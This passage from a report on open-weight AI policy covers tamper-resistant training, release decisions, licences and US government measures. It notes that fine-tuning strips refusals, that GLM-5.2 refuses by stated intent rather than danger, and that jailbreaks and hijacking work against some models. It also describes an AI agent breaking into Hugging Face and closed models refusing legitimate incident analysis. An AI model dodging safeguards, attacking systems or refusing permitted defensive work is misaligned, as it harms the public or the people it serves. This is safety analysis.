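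*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) describes a newer method that filters out medical text and also trains the model, throughout pretraining, to be bad at predicting it. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. That is a large improvement, but if the same ratio applied to a $100 attack, the attack would still cost only about $2,000.

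### Training a model to resist changes

Other researchers have proposed dozens of methods for training a finished model, meant to keep later changes from easily restoring the harmful behaviour. This would take much less compute than repeating pretraining. Casper and colleagues note that papers introducing these methods often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. When other researchers test the same methods, the best resist only several hundred training steps. This is partly because each method trains the model against a narrow range of attacks, and a real attacker can choose an attack outside that range.

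*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including five with such protections, against the same set of modifications. It counted a modification as successful only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge, because a badly damaged model would be of little use to an attacker. Every model failed, reaching at least 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how fully a model helps with harmful requests.

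The most promising protection reduced the worst score by 0.12 but cut the model's accuracy on the general test from about 45% to 18%, and few people would choose such a model. Some protections helped against a much weaker attack, so they may still discourage people who make little effort. The main study used models with up to 8 billion parameters, and in early tests, models with 32 and 70 billion were no more resistant.

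Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data also made the models more willing to help with harmful requests. A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own documents should therefore retest whether the model refuses such requests, even if nobody intended to change that behavior.

### Problems that remain open

Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems. Several concern the weaknesses of filtering and tamper-resistant training. Another is whether a model without knowledge of a dangerous subject is much less useful than one with expert knowledge when both can search the web, which nobody has properly tested. Human experts search better than novices, so one guess is that the model without this knowledge might still be less useful.

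Researchers don't agree on which modifications a developer should test before release, and testing all of them would cost too much. Sites such as Hugging Face also host huge numbers of modified models that nobody has checked.

A developer could release a model in stages to learn about misuse while it can still change course. One proposal would let users run most of the model while the developer keeps some layers on its own servers. But an attacker might reconstruct the missing layers, and sending data back and forth for every token makes the model slow. Another proposal is to publish the model in encrypted form, but current methods handle only tens of millions of parameters, thousands of times fewer than leading open models have.

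Tracing a model after release is also difficult. Developers can hide an identifying mark in the weights or in the text the model produces, but fine-tuning or compression can make current marks undetectable. Researchers can sometimes tell from the weights alone which model another was derived from, but doing this for all of Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, and the methods are less reliable for models made by combining several others.

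Companies have little commercial reason to solve these problems. A durable safeguard costs money and could make a model less useful, while much of the benefit goes to the public. Casper and colleagues add that some major open developers don't promise legal protection to outsiders who test their models' safeguards in good faith.

### What developers publish before an open release

Casper and colleagues also checked what ten organisations had written about these safeguards for their most downloaded model families of 2025. The table shows five of the ten.

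| Developer and model | Removal of unsafe training data | Tests of a deliberately modified version |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, gpt-oss | One paragraph | A separate paper |
| Google, Gemma 3 | One to three sentences | Nothing |
| Alibaba, Qwen3 | One to three sentences | Nothing |
| DeepSeek, R1 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.5 | Nothing | Nothing |

None of the ten organisations mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged release or ways to trace their models. The survey covers only what developers wrote, so some may have done more than they reported, and it doesn't judge the quality of their work. Still, Google published no more than Alibaba on either count, so the difference is not simply between American and Chinese companies.

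OpenAI's release of gpt-oss is also the clearest example of a developer using a risk threshold and outside review. OpenAI defined "High" risk before testing, and SecureBio ran part of the evaluation. Google has thresholds too, and warned in 2025 that an upcoming version of its closed Gemini 2.5 Pro might reach one. But Google's Gemma 3 report did not discuss how dangerous the open model might become after modification.

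The survey does not cover Meta or Moonshot. Wallace and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 3 as an example of the older approach of testing whether the released version refuses unsafe requests. Meta has also said that it removes harmful material from its training data. O'Brien and colleagues found that no developer making this claim had given precise details of what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result. Moonshot's Kimi K3 got outside review before its weights were due, in the British and American hacking tests, but those tests covered no other danger.

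Z.ai changed its practice within two months. In June 2026, it released GLM-5.2 without publishing a safety framework, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. In August, it decided to hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. Axios reports that Z.ai gave selected security partners access in controlled environments while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards. Z.ai also published the model's scores on two hacking tests and admitted that it could not control how people used or modified the model after release.

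*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this two-week restriction with the policy at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. The delay gives partners a chance to find and repair some flaws before everyone has the model, but it is too short for most organisations to prepare. Users can also remove any refusals that Z.ai strengthened in that time.

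### Harmful requests to GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek

Refusals still matter for people who use a model without modifying it, as most customers of apps and hosting services do. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, tested GLM-5.2 on tasks in offensive hacking and in biology with possible military uses. The Next Web, citing TechCrunch, reports that the model refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. A model that refuses that often will also refuse to help with legitimate security work.

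The US testing center CAISI got more mixed results in July. GLM-5.2 refused most of thirty hacking requests with an openly malicious purpose. It still refused most of them when CAISI added publicly known jailbreaks, which often made its answers less detailed. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building working attacks with no stated criminal aim. Its refusals seem to depend more on stated intent than on how dangerous the work is, so a user could get help by not mentioning a malicious purpose. This would also explain why SaferAI saw no refusals, if its tasks did not sound malicious.

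GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models, though fewer than the other Chinese models CAISI tested. It did fairly well against hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document for an AI agent to read. None of 31 public hijacking methods worked on it. When CAISI used software to search for new methods, GLM-5.2 took longer to hijack than other open-weight models but less time than the closed American ones.

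DeepSeek's earlier models were much easier to misuse. In September 2025, CAISI reported that R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. GLM-5.2's results nine months later show that a Chinese open-weight developer can train much better refusals. But CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its refusals intact, so the results don't measure how much protection is left once someone modifies the weights. CAISI describes them as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

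### Defenders' use of open models and the failures of closed ones

The best evidence that open weights can improve security comes from an attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. An AI agent system broke into part of the company's infrastructure, stole credentials and moved between its computers over a weekend. To investigate, Hugging Face wanted AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried closed models through their APIs, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker.

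Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and no stolen credentials or attack data left the company. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face had first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work. The attack involved OpenAI's closed models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one it had not yet released.

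This is a single case, and Hugging Face benefits commercially when people use the open-weight models it hosts. But the incident is a counterexample to a common argument against open models, that defenders can always get what they need from a closed lab. Registering with a lab beforehand might have prevented the refusals, but Hugging Face would still have had to send stolen credentials to another company during an attack. Hugging Face said the incident was not an argument against safeguards on closed models, and advised other organisations to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

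Open models can also help defenders find software flaws before attackers do. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, including over 1,000 that it rates high or critical, some of them in the Linux kernel. It offers to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. Defenders still have to fix each flaw and persuade users to install the fix, and attackers can exploit the delay, as Epoch AI's Firefox test showed.

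Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. In The Next Web's summary, a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot. Papadatos seems right about hospitals and similar organisations, which rarely have the staff to run a large model. Delangue's argument is stronger for companies like his own and for the software suppliers that hospitals depend on.

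Closed models have many safety failures too. The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of dangerous request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards within days of its release. Keeping OpenAI's models private also did not protect Hugging Face from them.

A closed lab, unlike an open-weight developer, can block a jailbreak for every user once it is found. Anthropic did this with Amazon's method, and xAI and Google can do it with the jailbreaks Far.ai found. AISI found that open models trail closed ones at hacking by four to seven months. During that time, a closed lab can use safeguards to limit who uses a new ability, and defenders can prepare for its arrival in models that anyone can download.

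### Whether competition has weakened safety work

Competition can weaken safety work when developers judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of models already available. OpenAI judged gpt-oss partly this way, comparing it with models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. If a rival publishes a capable model with few safeguards, the next developer can release something equally dangerous and truthfully say that it adds little risk, so the most careless developer sets the standard for everyone else. OpenAI's results do not suggest that it needed this argument to justify releasing gpt-oss, which also stayed below the company's fixed threshold, but it might need it for a more capable model.

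Competition also directly rewards developers for giving models dangerous skills. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find security flaws and used its scores on hacking tests to promote it. Customers want a model that can find flaws in their own code, so other developers have a reason to do the same.

Risk testing has spread well beyond the closed American labs. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory publishes its own assessments of severe AI risks, and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) had reached version 1.5 by February. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2 but delayed releasing the weights of its next model. Open weights have also allowed people outside the labs to do safety research. Hossain and colleagues could not have run their tests on closed models, and other researchers have used the models published with *Deep Ignorance*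 to challenge its conclusions.

It is hard to say how much of this came from competition, because models also became more capable over the same period, which gave developers a reason to test them regardless of their rivals. The survey by Casper and colleagues covers only one year, so it can't show whether reporting has improved or declined.

Developers have mostly adopted testing, along with refusals that users can remove. Tests help a developer decide whether to publish a model, but they don't protect anyone if it publishes a dangerous one anyway. Wallace and colleagues warned in 2025 that even small open models might eventually reach OpenAI's "High" level, and that developers would then need new ways to stop users from training them for dangerous tasks. They also called for society to invest more in defences against biological and cyber threats, which would help whether the attacker's model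 was open or closed.

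## How companies decide to release or withhold weights

Developers decide whether to publish a model's weights based partly on safety tests, which can show how dangerous the model might become, and partly on how they make money. A company that sells chips, cloud services or advertising can give a model away more easily than one that sells access to the model. Since 2025, Chinese competition has helped lead OpenAI and Meta to release open weights again. Moonshot, a Chinese rival, has begun to require agreements from the companies that host its models.

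### What a company gains and gives up

Nvidia has the most obvious reason to publish models. Models need chips to run, so a free model that attracts new users creates demand for Nvidia's products, whoever trained it. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Alibaba gain in a similar way, because most people who want to use a large open model have to rent the machines to run it.

In July 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that releasing Llama openly cost the company little revenue because it didn't make its money by selling models. That argument is weaker now that Meta offers its newer Muse models to developers through its own API, because anyone who hosts an open version competes with that service.

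Publishing weights can also make a small company better known. Moonshot kept its first Kimi model closed. According to Interconnected, the response was so poor that the company decided to publish the weights of later models, and in July 2026 Kimi K3 reached the front page of the New York Times. Openness may also help with hiring. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that engineers take pride in seeing others follow their work, which gives an open company some appeal.

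Some developers don't have enough chips to serve everyone who wants their model. US export controls have restricted Chinese labs' access to advanced chips since 2022, and Kyle Chan of Brookings told Scientific American that the labs "talk about it all the time". When a Chinese lab such as Moonshot publishes a model's weights, hosting companies can run the model on machines they have already paid for. Chan thinks the chip shortage makes open weights more attractive to Chinese labs, but that it doesn't fully explain why they publish them.

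The main cost of releasing weights is lost revenue, since a host can sell the model without having paid to train it. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that some open-weight labs also report difficulty raising money because the weights are free. Hedlin suggests that closed labs sell American open-weight developers the right to train on the closed models' outputs, which would give the closed labs some income from open models.

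Published weights also help rivals. A competitor can fine-tune them instead of training its own model, or use them to generate training data. In Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg writes that companies copy each other's innovations within months and that "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable". If he is right, a company gives up much less by publishing a model a few months old than by publishing its newest.

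Finally, a developer has to consider misuse, knowing that it can't recall the weights if it turns out to have been wrong.

### OpenAI's return to open weights

OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for about nine months in 2019 because it feared misuse, and then published it. The following year, it offered GPT-3 only through an API. It kept publishing other kinds of model, such as the speech recogniser Whisper, but published no language model until 2025.

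On 31 January 2025, eleven days after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was asked on Reddit about publishing weights. He replied that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy, but that some of his colleagues disagreed and changing the strategy wasn't the company's highest priority.

At the end of March, Altman said OpenAI would release an open-weight reasoning model in the coming months. In June he postponed it until later in the summer, saying the researchers had done something unexpected that would be worth the wait. On 11 July he postponed it again, without a new date, so that OpenAI could run more safety tests, and noted that the company could not take the weights back once they were out. OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, after testing a copy it had deliberately made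 more dangerous.

OpenAI gave up little of its most valuable business by releasing gpt-oss. By its own account, the larger gpt-oss model performed close to o4-mini, one of its cheaper reasoning models. Two days after the release, it launched GPT-5, a much better model whose weights it withheld. In October 2025 it also published gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss that check content against a written policy. They help other developers filter their own models' output and are not a new generation of general-purpose models.

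### Meta's changes of course

Zuckerberg's 2024 case for openness included a safety argument. Time quotes him as arguing that if everyone has similar models, governments and companies with more computing power can restrain people who misuse them. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on AI risk, replied that large actors aren't always benevolent, and that authoritarian states would probably use models like Llama to strengthen their hold on power.

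A year later Zuckerberg was more cautious. In a letter reproduced in VentureBeat's *Mark Zuckerberg says developing superintelligence is now in sight*, he wrote that "personal superintelligence", meaning AI beyond human ability that serves each individual's goals, would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. Fortune (2025) contrasted this with his claim the year before that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future".

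Zuckerberg had other concerns besides safety. On an earnings call that week, he said that some models were becoming too large for most outsiders to use, and wondered whether sharing them would mainly help competitors. Meta was also hiring researchers from its rivals with pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so it had more invested in whatever those researchers produced.

In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, but withheld the weights. The Ars Technica article *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) describes the model as a clean break with Llama, although Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include open models.

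The first came on 10 August. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model that is small enough to run locally and licensed under Apache 2.0. According to Verdict, Meta pretrained it by distilling Muse Spark, using the larger model's token probabilities as well as its text.

On 15 October Meta followed with a much larger model. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), it has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active, and can run on two Apple desktop computers with 512 GB of memory each. Meta gave it additional safety training because of the open release.

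The two models have different licences. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, Willison (2026) welcomed the small model's permissive terms as an improvement on the "janky Llama licenses of old". Muse Spark Open uses Meta's own licence, with "limited commercial terms" that Meta says allow many developers to use it for free. The difference makes commercial sense because the large model is the one that hosts could sell in competition with Meta's API.

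Zuckerberg argues in his August essay that openness can balance power. If only one person had a superhumanly good lawyer, he says, that person would win cases they ought to lose, but the courts would be fairer if everybody had one. He applies the same reasoning to hacking, where he expects defenders to have more computing power than criminals. In his view, "the most dangerous scenario" is that labs train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

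The comparison with lawyers works less well for biological weapons, where an attack can be much quicker than the defence. Zuckerberg concedes that there are few precedents for judging this risk, and says that Meta should adjust its strategy if harmful examples begin to appear. That policy is reasonable for a closed model, but once weights are published, the adjustment would come too late to withdraw the model that caused the harm.

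The essay also describes a new check on these decisions, in which Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them. Zuckerberg says he shouldn't be the sole decision-maker, but he still controls a majority of the shareholder votes that elect those directors, which limits how far they can resist him.

### Google, Nvidia and Anthropic

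Google has released the weights of its Gemma models since February 2024. The models use much of the research behind its closed Gemini models, but they are small enough to run on a phone or a single graphics card, where Gemini can't run, so they take little business from it. The largest version of Gemma 4, from 2026, has 31 billion parameters. Google released Gemma 4 under the Apache 2.0 licence instead of the custom terms it had used before.

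Nvidia has gone much further. It has published Nemotron models since 2023, including some based on Meta's Llama, but it greatly increased their size with the Nemotron 3 family. The first Nemotron 3 model, released in December 2025, had 30 billion parameters, and the largest, released in June 2026, had 550 billion. Company filings from early 2026 showed plans to spend $26 billion on open-weight models. In March 2026, Nvidia also formed a coalition with Mistral and other developers, and it is supplying computing power to train a shared base model. Nvidia has no leading closed model whose sales these releases could damage.

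Anthropic has never published the weights of a Claude model. It sells access to Claude, so publishing the weights would let other hosting companies offer its main product. It also argues that open weights may help attackers more than defenders. Both are reasons to withhold the weights, so Anthropic's behaviour alone can't show which matters more to it.

Withholding the weights also lets Anthropic give different people different access to the same abilities. In April 2026 it offered Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at hacking, only to selected organisations so that they could find and repair flaws. It did much the same in June with Mythos 5, while the public got the more restricted Fable 5. A developer of open weights can also give defenders early access, as Z.ai did for two weeks with GLM-5.3, but once the weights are published, the public has the same model as the defenders.

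### Alibaba and Moonshot

Alibaba publishes many Qwen models but has kept some of the best closed. It introduced Qwen3-Max, which has more than a trillion parameters, in September 2025 and offered it only through its own services. Interconnected describes this approach as a way to earn revenue and get users accustomed to Alibaba's cloud, the largest in China. The smaller open models can serve the same purpose by getting developers used to Qwen before they need a stronger version.

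Moonshot has no large cloud business to support it. It introduced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and sold access to it for 11 days before publishing the weights on 27 July, as it had promised. During that time, no other company could sell access to K3 for less. British and American government testers examined the model before anyone could download it, though there is no evidence that Moonshot waited for that reason.

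Moonshot gained less from the delay than it might have, because it ran short of computing power within days and stopped taking new subscribers. It needed other companies to serve the demand. Under the terms of its earlier models, it would have earned nothing from their sales, but it changed those terms for K3.

### The licences for Kimi K2 and Kimi K3

Kimi K2, released in July 2025, used the MIT licence with one added condition about displaying the model's name. The Kimi K3 licence keeps that condition and adds another for companies that sell access to models.

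| | Kimi K2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Products that must prominently display the model's name | Those with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue | The same |
| Companies that sell access to models | No extra condition | Need a separate agreement with Moonshot if they and their affiliates have over $20 million in revenue in any 12 months |
| Exemptions from these conditions | None | Internal use, and use through Moonshot or its certified partners |

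The $20 million threshold applies to a company's whole revenue, not just what it earns from K3. Interconnected calls the figure "comically low", since almost every cloud company that resells models exceeds it. By comparison, Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* required only companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get a special licence, which affected a handful of Meta's largest rivals.

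The condition also depends on a company's business, as well as how it uses K3. A large cloud company that sells access to any language models needs an agreement before it puts K3 into a commercial product, even if it never offers K3 as a service. An ordinary software company can build K3 into a product without an agreement, and so can a company that only passes requests on to a host, which is most of what OpenRouter does.

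The licence doesn't set a fee. Interconnected thinks it a good bet that Moonshot will get a share of what hosts earn, and says US companies are already making these agreements. If so, the share raises the lowest price a host can afford to charge:

p = c / (1 − s)

where c is the host's cost of producing a million tokens, s is Moonshot's share of sales, and p is the price at which the host breaks even. If a host's cost is $2 and Moonshot took 20%, the host would need to charge $2.50, and Moonshot would get 50 cents without having to run the model. Hosts could still compete by lowering their own costs, but the price would no longer fall to the cost of the computing alone.

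Early prices fit this account. Willison found seven companies offering K3 through OpenRouter on the day the weights came out, most of them at Moonshot's prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. But one day is too soon to judge, because the hosts may have copied Moonshot's prices while they worked out their costs, and K3 is expensive to run in any case. The prices also don't show how much of the money reaches Moonshot.

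Moonshot can also use its agreements to favour particular hosts. Companies above a certain size must display "Kimi K3" in their products unless they buy from Moonshot or a certified partner, which gives hosts another reason to become certified.

A host's terms can add restrictions that the published licence lacks. Databricks' terms for Kimi models forbid customers from using the models or their outputs to build or distil a competing model. Thinking Machines used text from Kimi K2.5 to begin training Inkling, but it could not do the same with a Kimi model from Databricks if Inkling counts as a competitor. The K3 licence doesn't forbid this, so a developer that runs its own copy has more freedom. The stricter terms would benefit Moonshot, which Anthropic accuses of copying Claude.

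The new licence has a drawback for Moonshot too. American hosts could previously download a model without dealing with its maker. The US government can block a contract with Moonshot more easily than a download.

### Marginal risk as a test for release

OpenAI judged gpt-oss partly by its marginal risk. As a formula, that is

ΔR = R(with the release) − R(without it)

where R is the expected harm over some period. The test stops a company from blaming a model for information that anyone could find in a textbook. It also recognises that withholding a model does little good if people can download an equally capable one elsewhere.

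A company's estimate of how much risk a release adds depends heavily on what it assumes would happen otherwise. A closed model with the same abilities is not an equal alternative, because its developer can block requests and ban accounts. An open model that a rival is about to publish is harder to account for. If it will come out in two months and be just as dangerous, releasing first adds two months of exposure, not a permanent increase. But the rival can reason the same way, so each company can use the other's expected release to excuse its own.

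Small increases in risk add up across releases, as OpenAI's researchers acknowledged when they tested gpt-oss. If a criminal without AI had to spend $100,000 on skilled help to carry out an attack, and each new open model cut that cost by a quarter, the first model would reduce it to $75,000, the second to about $56,000 and the third to about $42,000. A company that refuses to publish any model that halves the cost of an attack would approve all three if it compared each with the models already available, but would refuse the third if it compared each with a world without AI.

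The April 2026 version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* largely uses the fixed comparison. It covers catastrophic outcomes that people could not bring about "with existing tools and resources but without access to general-purpose AI". Several of its hacking scenarios similarly depend on whether a model makes an attack much cheaper or faster than it would be without frontier AI. A rival's release therefore doesn't raise the baseline. Meta also compares its models with similar ones from other companies, but mainly to anticipate risks and put its results in context.

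Meta also changed the wording of its main test. The 2025 test was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. On a natural reading, a model can't do that if a rival's model also enables the scenario, so another company's release could have made Meta's model acceptable. The new test is whether a model would "substantially contribute", which Meta defines as being "a material factor" in the outcome. More than one company's model can meet that definition.

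But the consequences of failing the test became milder. Under the 2025 version, Meta was not to release a model at "high" risk. The 2026 version allows Meta to deploy such a model if safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". In one example, safeguards against biological misuse are good enough if the model refuses or answers safely at least 80% of the time on a standard test and at least 40% of the time against typical attempts to get around them.

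Refusal rates like these mean little once people have the weights. The framework partly accounts for this by requiring Meta to consider attackers who retrain the model when it assesses an open release. It also commits Meta to train a test version in dangerous subjects to estimate how capable the model could become, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Applied strictly, the framework would rule out publishing the weights of any high-risk model, since no known safeguard withstands determined retraining. But Meta could easily apply it less strictly by testing only against weak attackers.

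Meta says Muse Spark Open met the thresholds for release under what it now calls its Superintelligence Scaling Framework. It put detailed results in the model card, a technical summary published with the weights, and promised the full evaluation report "soon". Because that report will come out after the weights, outside experts who find a mistake in it will be too late to affect the release.

Under a fixed comparison, Meta could end up withholding a model even if a Chinese lab has already published an equally dangerous one, which would hurt legitimate users and barely improve safety. The most sensible rule probably combines marginal risk with an absolute limit that stays the same whatever rivals release, roughly as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

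### Clauses about rivals' releases

OpenAI said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, that it might adjust its safety requirements if another leading developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". The policy itself, the *Preparedness Framework*, sets four conditions for doing so. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the situation has changed, publicly acknowledge that it is making an adjustment, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

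The policy has remained in force. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. In it, the company said the Preparedness Framework was still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

One argument for the clause is that if a dangerous ability is already freely available, strict limits on OpenAI's customers may inconvenience them without making anyone safer. It is also better for the company to state in advance when it will relax its policy than to quietly ignore it. The requirement to announce any change gives outsiders a chance to object.

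The conditions are weaker than they look, however, and OpenAI itself judges whether they are met. Its safeguards need only be "more protective" than the rival's, so if the rival has almost none, OpenAI could weaken its own a great deal and still meet that condition. The condition about overall risk is itself a marginal-risk test, so once a rival has raised the general level of danger, almost any change by OpenAI will seem to add little to it.

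Open-weight models could easily trigger the clause. Users can remove their safeguards, so the first one to reach OpenAI's "High" level would almost certainly lack safeguards comparable to those on a closed model. On that reading, a single open release from any leading lab could justify weaker protection on closed models used by hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI would still have to meet the other conditions, but none of them sets a minimum standard.

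Fortune (2025) reports that critics singled out the clause when OpenAI published it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, objects more broadly that the policy "isn't much of a commitment", because it doesn't specify how sure OpenAI has to be that its safeguards work.

Like OpenAI, other developers have made their caution depend on what competitors do. Google DeepMind said in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. A 2024 version of Anthropic's policy, since replaced, allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it did so, Anthropic would also have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

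Meta's April 2026 framework has no such clause, but Zuckerberg's essay makes a similar argument. He writes that delaying American releases "even by a month" could put the country's leadership at risk, and that labs can take more time over safety when they are more than a few months ahead. How cautious labs are would then depend on how close their competitors are, without any of OpenAI's written conditions.

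### Which decisions competition changed

The evidence that Chinese competition influenced a release is clearest for gpt-oss. Altman told reporters in August 2025 that the prospect of the world building mostly on Chinese open models was a major factor in OpenAI's decision to publish it, though not the only one. That statement and his remarks after R1 make the influence hard to doubt, but they don't establish that OpenAI would otherwise have released no open model.

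Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg also publicly presented Meta's return to open weights as critical to challenging DeepSeek and Moonshot. He had announced the plan to publish open Muse models in April, three months before Kimi K3 appeared, so K3 can't have prompted it. K3 may have affected the timing or the size of the model Meta was willing to release.

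Moonshot moved to open weights in response to the market, if Interconnected is right that Moonshot's closed first model failed to attract users. The reasons for the K3 licence are less certain. The most likely is a need for revenue, since training such a large model is expensive and Moonshot is expected to go public, but this is Interconnected's interpretation, which Moonshot has not confirmed.

For several other decisions, the link to competition is only a guess based on timing or commercial interest. OpenAI postponed gpt-oss on the same day in July 2025 that Moonshot released Kimi K2, which led to speculation that OpenAI wanted to improve its model first. OpenAI gave safety testing as the reason, and its tests were unusually thorough. Nvidia released its larger Nemotron models as Chinese models were becoming popular, but it would have gained from free models anyway. Alibaba may have kept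 some Qwen models closed because it was competing for cloud customers or because the models were expensive to train.

Meta's caution in 2025 is the hardest to interpret, because Zuckerberg mentioned both safety and the risk of helping competitors, and Llama 4 had just done badly. When Meta published a large model again in October 2026, its models were much more capable, so the safety concerns should have grown. This suggests that commercial reasons mattered a good deal in both decisions, although Meta had also expanded its safety testing in the meantime.

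Anthropic still hasn't published any weights, despite the same competition from Chinese models that drew OpenAI and Meta back to releasing theirs. It restricted Mythos because of what the model could do, and did so before Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 brought open models closer to the frontier in hacking.

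## What governments allow, encourage and restrict

As of December 2026, the United States, the European Union and China all still let developers publish model weights. The US government encourages American open models and has spent much of 2026 debating what to do about Chinese ones. The EU imposes safety duties on developers of the most powerful models, whether open or closed. China's leaders praise openness but could block a release at any time.

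### US support for open weights

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, advised President Biden on whether to restrict open weights. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government keep testing models, compare the risks of open models with those of closed models and existing technology, and be ready to act if the evidence changed.

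In January 2025 the Biden administration issued an export rule that would have required companies to get a licence before sending abroad the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The rule exempted published weights. The Trump administration dropped it in May, before companies had to comply.

President Trump's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, moved federal policy from tolerating open models to encouraging them. It argued that open models had geopolitical value because they could become worldwide standards in business and research, but it left the decision to release a model with the developer. The plan told agencies to make computing power easier for start-ups and academics to get and to help small businesses adopt open models, but it provided no money for training them. It did not prompt the most important American release of that summer, gpt-oss,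 which OpenAI had announced months earlier.

Some public money followed in August 2025, when the National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised Ai2, the maker of Olmo 3, a total of $152 million to build open models for science. That is less than 1% of the $26 billion Nvidia later planned to spend on open-weight models.

### Proposed and adopted measures against Chinese models

Days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios reported that US officials were looking for ways to discourage American companies from using Chinese models without banning them. ChinaTechNews.com's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which summarises the Axios report, mentions cybersecurity warnings and limits on government purchases. It adds that the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese labs on its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to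 supply. Another option was to make companies that host Chinese models liable for harm those models cause.

| Option | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Entity List | No reported new listings over distillation; Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025 |
| Limits on government purchases | Some bans, mainly on DeepSeek, but no general rule |
| Security warnings | A joint advisory in September, about distillation |
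| Liability for hosts | Not adopted |
| Sanctions for distillation | Threatened in July, not imposed |
| Public disclosure by companies that use Chinese models | Under discussion |

*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters report from 20 November, says officials had "stopped short of restricting or taking punitive action" against Chinese AI companies. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found no new Entity List action over distillation by mid-October.

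The Entity List would probably do less than its supporters hope, because it restricts what Americans can send to a company, and someone who downloads a model sends the company nothing. ChinaTechNews.com describes a listing as effectively blocking American access to a lab's technology, but Hugging Face, an American company, used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate its July break-in, eighteen months after Z.ai was listed. A listing can still hurt a lab by cutting it off from American chips and software, and by making American partners nervous.

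Limits on government purchases are easier to enforce, because an agency can refuse to pay for a product. Texas, New York and several federal agencies banned DeepSeek's app from official devices in early 2025. That spring the House Select Committee on China proposed banning all purchases of Chinese models by federal agencies and contractors, according to Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China's DeepSeek AI Is a 'Profound Threat'*. The government had not adopted such a ban by September 2026, when Reuters found a federal website using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

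The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) warns about distillation. It contains little information about whether companies can safely run Qwen on their own servers.

According to AsiaOne, the Treasury and the White House science office have discussed making firms such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Airbnb, whose customer service agent uses Qwen, says it runs mostly on American models and uses the Chinese ones only through approved American providers. Thomson Reuters uses a heavily retrained version of Qwen on its own machines. Unless companies also had to disclose where a model runs and how they have changed it, customers would see the same notice from these companies as from one that sends their data to China.

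### The House investigation

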